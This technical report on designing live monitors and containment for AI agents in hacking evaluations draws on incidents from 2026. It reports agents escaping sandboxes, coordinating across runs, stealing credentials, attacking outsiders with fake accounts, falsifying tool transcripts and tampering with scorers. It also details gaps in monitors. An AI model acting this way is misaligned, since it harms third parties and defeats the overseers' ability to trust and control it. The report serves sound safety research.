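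Anthropic accepts that checking every internet path beforehand and monitoring the evaluation logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, told Osmonbekov she was taken aback by how long the developers took to detect the behaviour and by the lack of real-time monitoring.

The claim that harm grows until someone notices is the weakest of the five as it stands. Evaluation runs end on their own, and both Gemini and Anthropic's research model stopped before their runs ended. There is no sign that any of the Claude attacks was still in progress when Anthropic found it.

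Undetected harm can still repeat and persist. Claude attacked the same company in four separate runs, and an alert during one might have prevented the next, unless they were running at the same time. Stolen credentials work until their owner replaces them, and an owner who has noticed nothing has no reason to do so. The package on PyPI reached new victims without any further action by Claude. These are reason enough for testers to find out about harm during the first bad run instead of three months later.

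### The air-gap objection

Several security practitioners think the sandboxes were simply badly built. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos argues that such tests should run in an air-gapped environment, meaning one completely separated from the internet. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls OpenAI's design a classic isolation failure because every supposedly separate agent could reach a shared server with network access.

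An air gap is stronger than an ordinary network rule. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, describes a published scale that rates sandbox barriers from 0 to 4. A barrier scores 2 if software enforces it but an operator could reconfigure it, and 4 if the protected resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox, for example because the sandbox has no network device. He puts OpenAI's network boundary at about 2, based on public information.

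The objection is very strong in the case of the incidents at Irregular. The agents there needed no sophisticated escape, and a machine with no network device stays offline even if two companies misunderstand each other. Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests.

That decision makes tests less realistic, which is the reason both Irregular and AISI have given for allowing internet access in some of them. Irregular had an interest in defending its methods, and neither organisation has published measurements of how much less accurate a sealed test is. Testers could also build a partial imitation of the internet inside the sandbox, but an agent might then fail because the imitation lacked something a real attacker would find.

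Sealing the sandbox can also make some tasks impossible, which encourages agents to look for a way out, as happened with the blocked spreadsheet task at OpenAI in May. OpenAI's models never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym (22 per cent), but those tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones agents discussed on their message board. An air gap therefore works best when testers have checked that the agent can finish the task without a network.

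Even a perfect air gap doesn't show what a model does inside it. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but found a way to read it, copied the answer and earned full reward. Other agents tried to alter their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from automated scorers, although OpenAI found no case where this changed the records its graders and monitors ultimately used. The message board needed no internet connection. None of this requires the model to escape, but it can make a test result worthless, and in training it can teach the model to cheat again.

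Testers also have to know that the air gap still exists. Anthropic and Irregular believed these tests were isolated, so advice to isolate them would have changed nothing unless someone had checked, and a supplier's assurance does not count as a check. A commentary in SC Media proposes that evaluators keep a dated record of the network policy actually in force for every run, so that they can later identify the runs a fault affected. OpenAI warns that several apparently unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can combine to open a gap in containment. It is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls still work. These probes are already a simple form of monitoring, although they check the barrier rather than the agent.

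In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, calls securing test environments alone a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motives, will search for any remaining holes. Her argument is persuasive for barriers made of complex software, where a better hacker finds more flaws, but less persuasive for a machine with no network device, since greater skill doesn't supply the hardware. Her main remedy is common standards to remove models' motive to cheat.

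Containment alone is enough for a limited class of tests. If a task needs no network, the tools are already installed, and the sandbox runs on separate hardware with no outside connection, a live monitor adds little protection for outsiders. The tester still needs to find cheating, but can usually do so after the run because only the score is at stake. Containment alone is not enough when a test needs the internet or the sandbox shares a server with other work, which is often the case for the tests that most closely imitate a real attack.

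Most of these critics don't reject monitoring. Horatau notes that builders of modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, assume that the sandbox will eventually fail and add monitoring to limit the damage. The TechRadar article faults the scale it prefers for omitting what happens after containment fails and how quickly a person hears about it. The critics' complaint that developers neglected basic engineering is fair, and better engineering would leave fewer escapes for a monitor to catch.

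### Monitoring without containment

A tester might instead leave the network open and rely on a very good monitor. The agent could then do harm until the monitor raised an alert and someone acted on it. Nobody can recall stolen data once the agent has sent it elsewhere, and other actions leave very little time to respond. The package on PyPI reached 15 systems in about an hour, whereas OpenAI needed more than five and a half hours after its 19 July alert to begin stopping runs. A working barrier would have blocked the upload without anyone reacting.

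Containment also makes monitoring easier. If a sandbox has no permitted route to the internet, any successful outside connection is a reason to stop the run, whatever the agent intended. On an open network, the monitor has to pick out the legitimate connections from many. Irregular says that existing tools struggle to tell requested attacks from unrequested ones. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that Irregular should have solved this before selling its services. He has a point about Irregular's responsibility, but the problem is hard, and each connection the tester removes leaves fewer for the monitor to assess.

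### Why the two must fail separately

Having both controls helps only if the fault that breaks one doesn't also break the other. The chance of an escape that nobody detects can be written as

P(undetected escape) = P(barrier fails) × P(monitor misses the escape, given that the barrier has failed).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the barrier fails in one run in 1,000 and the monitor misses one escape in ten. In 100,000 runs, about 100 escapes would occur and about ten would go unnoticed. But if whatever breaks the barrier always disables the monitor too, all 100 would go unnoticed. The monitor's performance in ordinary runs would then be almost no evidence of its value, because it would fail whenever the barrier did.

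An agent that steals the access needed to administer both the barrier and the monitor may be able to defeat them together. OpenAI's agents read sensor credentials on 19 July, but OpenAI doesn't report that they used them to interfere with its monitoring. OpenAI now recommends overlapping, independent controls for prevention, detection and mitigation, with additional protection for the controls themselves. It is also enforcing network isolation both at the sandbox and across the surrounding cluster of machines.

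Containment and monitoring can also depend on the same network route. An agent that gets around a monitored gateway also stops appearing in the gateway's log, so detecting the escape requires records from elsewhere, such as the host machine or the outer edge of the network.

A mistaken belief can make both containment and monitoring fail, even when nobody attacks them. Claude was told in its prompt that there was no internet access, so it took real companies for part of the exercise. An AI monitor with the same prompt and transcript might well have made the same mistake and judged Claude's attacks on those companies to be in scope. To catch the error, the monitor would have needed network records showing where the connections went.

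## What a live monitor should detect

Agents in a hacking test are told to attack, so a live monitor has to judge what they are attacking and whether the task allows it. AISI faced this problem in July 2026, when agents in one of its tests attacked real people without having to escape from anything.

### Telling permitted attacks from unpermitted ones

AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. It gave the models internet access, partly so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* (4 August 2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

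In the most serious run, Mythos 5 searched the code-sharing site GitHub for words connected with the exercise, found an unrelated project, and treated it as part of the test. It then attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the target relies on. It submitted malicious code to the project and created fake users to press the maintainer into accepting it. When an outsider warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied this and used a second fake account to support the denial. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Willison (2026) reproduces the 34.5-hour timeline of the run from AISI's technical report.

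AISI had no monitor watching the evaluation itself. Its general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI's stated reason for not having live monitoring is that expected and unauthorised behaviour can both involve offensive hacking, "which may be difficult to disambiguate robustly" (section 5.3 of the technical report, quoted in *Six results from building agent containment*).

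A monitor that looks only at the kind of action may not be able to tell an attack on the simulated network from an attack on a stranger's project, because an agent might write much the same malicious code for both. But the code goes to different places, and a monitor can check the destination without understanding the attack. This was harder in AISI's case because an agent that needed tools also had a legitimate reason to use GitHub. On a site like that, the monitor has to distinguish downloading from posting.

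A live monitor also needs to know what the test permits, which the agent's instructions may not fully cover. AISI did not tell its agents to keep their attacks off the open internet or to avoid manipulating people, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) read the published prompt and concluded that the agents had found loopholes in the rules and had not broken them. That is a fair reading of the wording, but a professional tester would know without being told not to target strangers. A monitor that relied only on the prompt could fail to flag behavior that exploits the same loopholes.

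The tester should therefore write a separate statement of scope for the monitor. It can be longer and stricter than the prompt, and it won't affect the agent's behaviour if the agent never sees it. It should list:

- the target machines by network address, because a fictional company's name can also belong to a real one, as in the misconfigured Irregular tests
- the operations the agent may perform on each outside service, such as downloading but not posting
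- the credentials it may use
- the runs that may share information
- the places where it may look for answers

If an action isn't on the list of permitted actions, the monitor should refer it to a person. With a strict list, the monitor will sometimes interrupt an agent that has found a clever but legitimate method. Testers who set open-ended tasks will have to accept some interruptions, or keep adding to the list as they learn what agents try.

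### Nine kinds of event

The incidents of 2026 suggest nine kinds of event that a monitor should detect. One action can belong to several of them.

| Event | Earliest visible sign | Innocent look-alike | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the boundary: the agent gets into a system that containment was supposed to close off | A successful connection to an address outside the permitted list | Traffic from the tester's own software | Cut the connection, end the run and check other runs with the same set-up |
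| Probing the boundary: the agent tests the barriers, or machines outside the task, for a way through | Refused connections or scans | An installer that keeps retrying a dead address | Investigate; pause the run if the agent changes method after a refusal |
| Misusing a permitted service: the agent uses a service it may reach for a purpose the task does not allow | An upload or message where the task needs only downloads | A temporary file that ordinary software leaves behind | Block the operation and pause the run |
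| Finding or using credentials: the agent obtains a password, key or token that the tester did not intend it to have | A secret in the output of a command or search | A credential the tester planted as part of the task | Record the find and warn the owner; stop the run if the agent tries the credential |
| Communication between runs: information passes between runs that should be separate | An agent opens something that another run wrote | A note an agent wrote for its own later use | Pause every run involved and close the channel |
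| Tampering with the scorer or the records: the agent tries to change how the tester judges the run or what the transcript shows | Reasoning about how to fool the scorer | Checking the required format of an answer | Stop the run, discard the score and preserve records from other sources |
| Effects on real people or systems: the agent changes something, or contacts someone, outside the test | A new account, message or code submission on a live site | The same action on a simulated site | Stop at once, warn those affected and undo what can be undone |
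| Fault in the test: the task or environment differs from what the tester intended | Many runs stuck at the same step, or a missing file | A task that is hard but sound | Pause the task for all agents and check it |
| Loss of the monitor's view: the monitor no longer receives complete or trustworthy records | A gap in the records while the agent is still running | An agent waiting for a long computation | Pause the run until the records return |

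A live monitor should have separate alerts for crossing the boundary and for affecting real people, because either can happen without the other. AISI's agents attacked real people without crossing a boundary, since AISI had left the internet open. The OpenAI agents that took over the company's package server in June had crossed a boundary well before the attack on Hugging Face.

Probing needs a narrow definition in a hacking test because competent hackers explore. AISI says agents often examine their sandbox to find out what they can access, and that none of the agents in its incident tried to break out. An agent that lists the programs on its own machine is only exploring, while one that tests whether the network filter has a gap is probing.

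A monitor should distinguish between finding a credential and using it, because agents can come across other people's secrets by accident when owners leave them on public pages. OpenAI reports that during a training run in May, one of its agents with permitted web access was looking for a missing file. After several public searches failed, the agent used a Hugging Face token that its owner had accidentally exposed. Testing a credential also counts as using it. The agent that found 14 Hugging Face credentials in July confirmed that they gave write access to the site before sharing them. It would have been better for a monitor to step in when the agent first tried them than to wait for damage.

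OpenAI found that, in rare cases during training, agents learned to communicate through improvised channels. Some of these cases began with notes that agents had written into shared systems, often as a form of memory or to test the system. Other agents who found these notes sometimes inferred that they were not alone and could collaborate. One leftover note is therefore weak evidence of communication between runs, but a second agent reading or answering it is much stronger evidence. In July, the agents' reasoning often made this obvious. For example, Wijk and colleagues quote an agent that wrote "We've found other agents!" when it discovered the message board.

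Tampering can affect the target of a test as well as its scorer. From 9 July, an OpenAI agent replaced the package server's copy of a trusted test program with its own version, so that the machine it was supposed to attack would run the agent's code. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it. Other agents worked on disguising how they had obtained their flags because they expected the scorer to check. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never implemented this check. An agent can have a motive to tamper that the tester doesn't anticipate, and its reasoning about the scorer may be the only early sign.

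The monitor should raise an alert for loss of view even if nobody caused it deliberately. While the records are missing, the monitor can't rule out any of the other eight events, and Lu treats inadequate monitoring as a reason to stop a run. A short pause is usually a minor disruption by comparison. In a timed test, however, the tester may prefer to end the run and start again.

### Why single actions mislead

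After its July incident, AISI measured how often models launch supply-chain attacks that nobody requested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eight models on 100 invented hacking challenges. Each challenge had a specified target and began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. Another AI model simulated the results of the tested model's commands, so no command reached a real system.

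Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an out-of-scope target in 60 per cent of runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent, and the other four models in 1 per cent or less. AISI had reported similar figures for the two OpenAI models, Astra and Sol, in September. A pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of fully simulated runs, and Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

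The Astra figure is hard to apply to real networks because Astra might behave differently if it thought its commands were reaching real systems. In 89 per cent of its runs, Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated, compared with 24 per cent for Sol. Astra's attacks still went outside the assigned task, so a monitor should have flagged them whether or not the systems were real.

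The order of events matters more for designing a monitor than the final percentages. The agents typically went through five stages: investigating a third party, preparing an attack, creating a fake identity, influencing a human reviewer and delivering the malicious code, though some skipped the reviewer. An alarm at delivery would come too late. An alarm at the investigation stage would interrupt many runs that were not going to do harm, because all eight models frequently investigated third parties, including the models that never delivered malicious code.

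The monitor should probably stop the run when the model creates a fake identity. This is the first stage that affects anything outside the test, and a model shouldn't need a false account on a public site to break into a simulated network. The earlier stages can still justify monitoring the run more closely and requiring less evidence to stop it later.

A run that ends without an attack may still deserve an alert. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not go through with an attack, they mainly cited practical obstacles in their reasoning, such as being unable to open an account, while Opus 5 mainly cited harm or scope. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, but that is less reassuring if it mostly gave up because the attack was difficult. A monitor that recorded only completed attacks would not distinguish GPT-5.5's runs without an attack from Opus 5's.

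Single actions were also poor evidence in AISI's worst real run. Programmers search GitHub for projects, open accounts, submit code and comment on other people's submissions every day. The agent's comment supporting its own code would have looked normal to a monitor that saw nothing else. It was deceptive because the agent controlled both the account that submitted the code and the one that commented on it, which only the history of the run could reveal. A monitor should therefore record every account and file an agent creates and every outside contact it makes, and check later actions against that record.

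### Patterns across several runs

Even a complete history of one run can omit an important step that happened in an earlier run. In AISI's incident, an agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A monitor checking those later runs for the creation of a fake identity would have found nothing, because an earlier agent had already created it.

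On OpenAI's message board, agents divided work in ways that made little sense within a single run. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents ran experiments that could have ruined their own chances of success to gather information for the others. Someone reading only one of those transcripts might have taken the experiment for a mistake. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about 10 per cent of all assignments during its active periods. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work traceable to it.

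To detect communication between agents, a monitor should check for information that originated in one run and then appeared in another, such as a password, file name or account. If an agent logs in to an account that it didn't create and the tester didn't supply, it must have learned about the account from another source. Similar behaviour doesn't prove communication, because copies of the same model working on the same task will often choose the same tools and make the same mistakes.

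A live monitor should count unusual events across all current runs as well as within each one, because some faults are visible only in the combined count. One agent that leaves a file on a package server has barely affected the test, but if 50 agents do so within a few hours, they are using the server for something other than installing packages. Similarly, a refused connection may mean little in one run, but it suggests a coordinated search or a faulty set-up if hundreds of agents try the same address. When the count rises, evaluators should pause the whole group, since stopping only the agent with the most suspicious transcript would leave the others with whatever it had shared.

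### Why test faults belong on the list

Figures from ExploitGym suggest that tests an agent can't complete as intended affect safety as well as measurement. The 198 of its 898 tasks that no model had solved made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. If OpenAI counted each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

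Wijk and colleagues call a task impossible if no attack through the specified flaw can succeed. ExploitGym's developers included such tasks by accident, because it can be hard to establish whether a flaw is exploitable. Some of the 198 unsolved tasks, however, may have been possible but too difficult for the models OpenAI tried. An agent also has trouble telling impossible tasks from difficult ones, and one trained for persistence will keep looking for another way to succeed.

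Time may explain part of the pattern. An agent that solves its task stops, while one with an impossible task keeps working and has more time to discover the message board. OpenAI found that participation in the board rose with reasoning effort, the amount of reasoning it let an agent do. It gave some agents far more than its public products allow, to measure the most the models could achieve. OpenAI concludes that the longer a model could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and eventually join the board. Difficulty and working time are therefore hard to separate, but either way, long runs on tasks that nobody has solved need the closest monitoring.

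Even trivial tasks can produce the same behaviour. In one OpenAI training task, an agent had to publish a post that showed a particular time on a mock social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, gave itself administrator rights and changed the time directly, and received a reward for doing so.

AISI's incident also involved a faulty test. In some runs, incorrect instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going outside the intended scope. This only partly explains the incident, because agents in other runs also attacked outsiders even though they had the information needed to solve the challenge properly. A faulty test makes out-of-scope behaviour more likely, but fixing every task wouldn't remove the need for a monitor.

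AISI is adding checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. Unlike every other kind of detection, these checks can work before a run starts. They can't catch everything, and OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended. During a run, a live monitor can look for a missing file, a tool that always returns the same error, or several agents that independently conclude the task is broken. Such agreement is a reason for a person to look at the task, though the agents could all be wrong.

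Removing every unsolved task would make a test safer but less informative, because a stronger model would show new abilities on those tasks. A tester could instead keep them, with shorter time limits, closer monitoring and no shared services. The tester should remove any task that a person has confirmed to be impossible, since it can only measure how an agent reacts to failure.

### An agent that believes a real site is fictional

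In AISI's worst run, Mythos 5 stated that the GitHub maintainer was a simulated "persona". To test how firmly it held to this, Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the run in a simulation, starting just before the agent submitted the malicious code. They edited the summary of earlier work that the agent relied on, inserting up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 included. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

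Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often poor. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, 90 per cent of its answers pointed to a file in the project meant for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. In 17 per cent, it argued that a proper exercise would never authorise an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. This assumes that the attack was authorised, which is what the model needed to establish. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but this is a guess because they had no access to the details of its training.

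Such arguments can also mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed a similar attack by Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made the attack seem justified. A live monitor should therefore ignore the agent's opinion of whether a site is real and check the address against the scope statement. If the address belongs to an outsider, someone should stop the run, even if the agent believes the site is fictional.

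The victim needs the same protection whatever the agent believed, but the agent's belief matters afterwards, when the developer decides what to fix. The developer should improve the prompt if it was false and misled the agent, and change the model if the agent explained away clear evidence.

Stopping the agent also leaves its earlier actions in place. In AISI's simulations, models that did not continue the attack typically did not try to undo what they had already done to the maintainer. A responder would have to withdraw the malicious code and warn the maintainer directly.

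### An agent that notes an action is out of scope and continues

Some agents on OpenAI's message board recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined in anyway. A written admission like this is about the best evidence a monitor can find, because it leaves no doubt that the agent understood the limit. The right response is to stop the run before the next step towards the target.

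An agent's admission that an action is out of scope isn't enough reason to stop it, since an agent that respects its limits may write the same sentence. In one of AISI's simulations, Opus 5 considered hijacking a GitHub project, described this as "categorically out of scope" and did not do it. A monitor that reacted to the words alone would have stopped a well-behaved agent. The monitor should compare the statement with what the agent does next, which is easiest if the software can briefly hold the next tool call.

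Many agents never write an admission. In the recreated AISI incident, models reasoned explicitly about real-world harm in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which they continued attacking, depending on the model. A monitor that waited for such reasoning would have missed the other 43 to 89 per cent. Admissions are useful for confirming an alert or raising one early, but their absence does not show that an agent is behaving safely.

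Järviniemi and colleagues learned more by asking direct questions. They took the same situations and asked each model separately whether attacking would harm a real person. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm someone real. The result depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in three models.

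This suggests that a monitor could put the question to a separate copy of the model, outside the run, and treat a "yes" as a reason to pause. This check would take few resources, but the monitor should not rely on it alone. As its run went on, Mythos 5 answered more often that the maintainer was simulated, so the quality of the answer may depend on how much of the agent's reasoning the copy has read. A copy that received only the task, the target and the proposed action might do better, although AISI did not test that arrangement as a monitor.

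### An agent that finds a leaked answer by permitted browsing

Suppose an agent is allowed to use the web to read about the software it has to attack, and one of its search results contains a published solution to the task. If the agent uses that solution, its score doesn't measure its hacking ability, even though it has crossed no boundary, used no one's credentials and affected no one outside the test.

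OpenAI says that most of the cheating it sees is finding answers on public websites or in a program's version history, the record of its earlier states. It also says that people often want agents to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to separate cheating from acceptable shortcuts in training. A tester can do this more easily for a single evaluation by deciding beforehand which sources the agent may consult. Without that decision, a monitor has no good basis for flagging the agent's behaviour as cheating.

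When an agent finds a solution online, its searches can help show whether it was looking for one. If a search for documentation happens to return a solution, the test is at fault, and the tester should block the page for other runs. A search for the test's name and the word "answers" suggests that the agent was looking for a way around the task. The tester should discard the score in both cases, but can learn much about the model only from the deliberate search.

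A leaked answer can lead to an emergency, even if it isn't one in itself. The OpenAI agent that used a stranger's Hugging Face token in May had started with ordinary public searches. In July, agents that had seen a flag they hadn't earned described themselves as "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to find it in their transcripts and disqualify them. Some then looked for ways to erase the evidence. Seeing a leaked answer may therefore give an agent a new reason to tamper with its records, and the tester loses little by ending the run because its score no longer counts.

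## The data and tools a monitor uses

The record of an agent's run is incomplete even if the agent doesn't tamper with it, because it shows what the agent asked for but not everything that happened as a result. A monitor therefore needs evidence from several sources, including some the agent can't access.

### Network, account and host records

Telemetry consists of records that the network, the account system or the host machine keeps independently of the agent's software. Network telemetry shows which machine contacted which address, when, and how much data it sent.

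Network records rarely show why an agent made a connection, and sometimes they don't show where it led. In July, OpenAI's agents sent some requests through the company's package server and then through public web services that load pages on a user's behalf. A log at the edge of the network would have recorded the package server contacting one of those services, but given little indication of which agent made the request or why. An agent may also find a route that nobody thought to log. In September, a model in an OpenAI training run reached the internet through DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses.

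Account telemetry shows who logged in, what they asked permission to do and which accounts they created. The 19 July alert came from such records. But an agent using stolen credentials appears in these records as the credentials' owner, and one with administrator rights can create accounts that look official. OpenAI's shared login had already weakened the records.

Host telemetry shows which programs start on a machine, which files they open and whether any of them gains extra permissions. OpenAI is installing more sensors for this purpose. A sensor isn't independent if it runs on a machine that the agent controls. On 9 July, two of OpenAI's agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. Sensors should therefore send each record straight to a store where the machine can add records but can't alter or delete existing ones. An agent that takes over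 the machine can then fake later records, but it can't remove the signs of the takeover.

### System-level recording with AgentSpy

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that records an agent's system calls. These are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or contact a network address.

A transcript records an agent's actions but not the steps within each one. If an agent runs a script that reads and uploads private keys, the transcript contains only the command that ran the script, not the files or the destination. AgentSpy starts the agent in a small virtual machine and records the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every program it launches. It then lists the commands, files and outside addresses involved, and applies fixed rules to find forbidden actions, such as reading a private key. No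 language model applies the rules, so the same record always gives the same result, and text designed to mislead an AI reviewer has no effect.

Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks three times each, using OpenAI's coding software with three language models. Among the tasks that agents passed in all three runs, the agent had done something unrelated to the task in 18 per cent of cases, read the grading files in 7 per cent, and not used the guidance that came with the task in 17 per cent. Checking only the results would not have revealed any of this.

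In a separate security test, the general rules detected four of the five categories of attack and raised no false alarms in 50 runs. This is promising, but the sample is so small that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 6 per cent, which would produce more alarms than responders could handle in an evaluation with tens of thousands of agents.

AgentSpy, as described, does post-run review, analysing the records after the agent has finished. Its rules against forbidden actions could work live, since a single system call is enough to show a violation. The rules would need rewriting for a hacking test, where reading a secret is often the assigned task. System calls also don't show intent. An agent that opens a grading file may be looking for the answers, or it may be searching every file in a folder for a word.

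### Decoys

A decoy is a fake password, file or server that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use of it raises an alarm. OpenAI lists "deception-based tripwires" among its new detection methods but does not describe them.

Bühler and colleagues describe a related method in SkillDetonate, a tool that checks add-on instructions for agents before anyone installs them. It replaces the contents of sensitive files with placeholders and reports a leak if data derived from a placeholder goes to an untrusted address. This would suit a hacking test because an agent could come across a placeholder while exploring without triggering a report.

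An untouched decoy proves very little, because the agent may never have come near it or may have recognised it as a decoy. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that more capable models are better at spotting synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to test them. Decoys can also distort the measurement if an agent wastes hours attacking a fake server. Testers should place decoys outside the task's scope and keep them clearly separate from any secrets they planted for the agent to find.

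### Tool calls and reasoning

Tool calls and their outputs give a monitor the exact wording of a command or message, which can be hard to reconstruct from thousands of system calls.

The chain of thought can show why a model took an action. Bühler and colleagues cite a case that OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent uploaded data to a public website without permission. The upload could easily look like theft in a network log, but the agent already had the correct data and made the upload only to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. The upload was still unauthorised, but a responder who knew the reason could look for the same problem in other runs that use the tool.

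An agent can falsify its reasoning by writing something untrue, but to falsify a tool record it has to interfere with the software that carries out its commands, as some agents did in July. Outsiders can also mislead a monitor by putting text aimed at AI reviewers on a web page. If the agent opens the page, that text becomes part of the tool output the monitor reads. Some developers return a model's reasoning only in encrypted form, so an outside tester can see the model's actions but not its chain of thought.

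### Activation probes

A language model produces text by calculating long lists of numbers, called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that looks for patterns in them. In its simplest form, it calculates a score

s = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations at one point in the run, w is a list of weights learned from labelled examples, and b is a constant. The probe raises a flag if s passes a threshold. This takes very little computing power because the model has already calculated h.

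A probe may detect something the agent hasn't written down. However, it gives a score without an explanation, and it may recognise only behaviour that resembles the examples it was trained on. OpenAI is still assessing whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

An agent can't edit its activations the way it edits a file, but training could change them. If a model lost reward whenever a probe raised a flag, it might learn to misbehave in ways the probe doesn't recognise. Probes also require access to the model's internals, so an outside tester can use them only with the developer's help.

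### OpenAI's pipeline of October 2026

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI described a monitoring system that combines most of these sources. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* sets out its four layers, which begin with lightweight checks on a large amount of activity and end with resource-intensive checks on a small amount.

Suppose that the agent in the earlier example starts scanning the package server for weaknesses. Probes examine its activations first. OpenAI has set them to catch as much as possible, at the cost of some false alarms, and it also passes on a random 5 per cent of the activity that they clear. If the probes miss the scan entirely, the chance that the sample includes at least one of n separate pieces of it is

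1 − 0.95ⁿ

assuming that OpenAI selects each piece independently. That comes to 5 per cent for one piece, 51 per cent for 14 and 95 per cent for 60. The sample is therefore likely to pick up a long scan eventually, but a single malicious upload would probably get through.

Next, a reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, looking for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate the evaluation. It has the same context the agent had when it acted, which helps it interpret odd-looking commands. But a false prompt, like the one in the Irregular tests, could mislead both the reviewer and the agent.

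If the reviewer finds the scan suspicious, an investigating agent takes over. It can check what the evaluation was for, read the monitored agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. OpenAI uses one investigator to look for security incidents that need intervention and another to look for behaviour that researchers should study even if it poses no immediate risk.

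For evaluations, training runs and internal coding, an automated security investigator further checks the transcript against network logs, other telemetry and past incidents. It then decides whether to alert a person, who can examine the affected systems and contain the problem. Some critical alerts also pause the run automatically.

Training runs for the most advanced models and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model. It checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, which matters because an agent can work for a long time without ending its turn.

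The pipeline checks network logs only after an AI reviewer has found something suspicious in the transcript, so it might never check the logs of an agent whose transcript looks innocent. Testers who copy the pipeline should therefore also add alarms that the network and host sensors raise without waiting for the reviewer, as OpenAI is doing.

### The March 2026 monitor and the cost of reviewing

OpenAI's earlier monitor for internal coding agents was simpler. It used a single model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, at its highest reasoning setting to review the agents' work, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (2026). By March 2026 it had run for five months and analysed tens of millions of coding sessions. None triggered the highest level of alert. About 1,000 triggered a moderate alert, and many of those came from deliberate tests of the monitor.

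These figures are weak evidence of how such a monitor would perform in a hacking test. A coding agent seldom has a good reason to attack anything, so an attack stands out. AiNews describes the monitor as a low-latency background reviewer, but the version that OpenAI used until 21 July began its review only when an agent handed control back to the user. METR and Redwood Research found that an agent could delay review indefinitely by continuing to work. The October system addresses this by also checking whenever an agent summarises its work, and by using evidence from outside the transcript.

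OpenAI reportedly said on 18 August 2026 that its monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much compute as the process it watches. At that rate, an evaluation that uses 1,000 hours of computing time would need another 200 for the monitor. OpenAI gave this figure before it described its four layers, so the current figure may differ. In an interview quoted on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had moved "a lot of compute" to the new monitoring systems.

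System-level recording seems to add much less overhead than having large models read transcripts, which probably accounts for most of the overhead of monitoring. Bühler and colleagues found no significant difference in an agent's running time with and without AgentSpy, though this doesn't prove that the difference is zero.

### Whether the transcripts were intact

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts from the July incident, about 7 per cent of those they evaluated. This appears to contradict OpenAI's statement that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see.

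Agents had found a way to make the transcript show one command while the machine ran another. In one test, the transcript showed a command that should have printed one word, but the recorded output was a different word that the agent had arranged in advance. But the agent had to set this method up through actions that remained visible in the transcript, and it couldn't see any output that was missing from the transcript.

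The 7 per cent figure applies to a group made up mostly of agents that had used the message board, where other agents were sharing the falsification tool, so the rate among all the tens of thousands of agents was probably much lower. Within the group, the figure may be too low, because the AI classifier that found the 96 cases missed others, including one by the agent that started the board. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that falsification more sophisticated than the small tests they found would be harder to detect.

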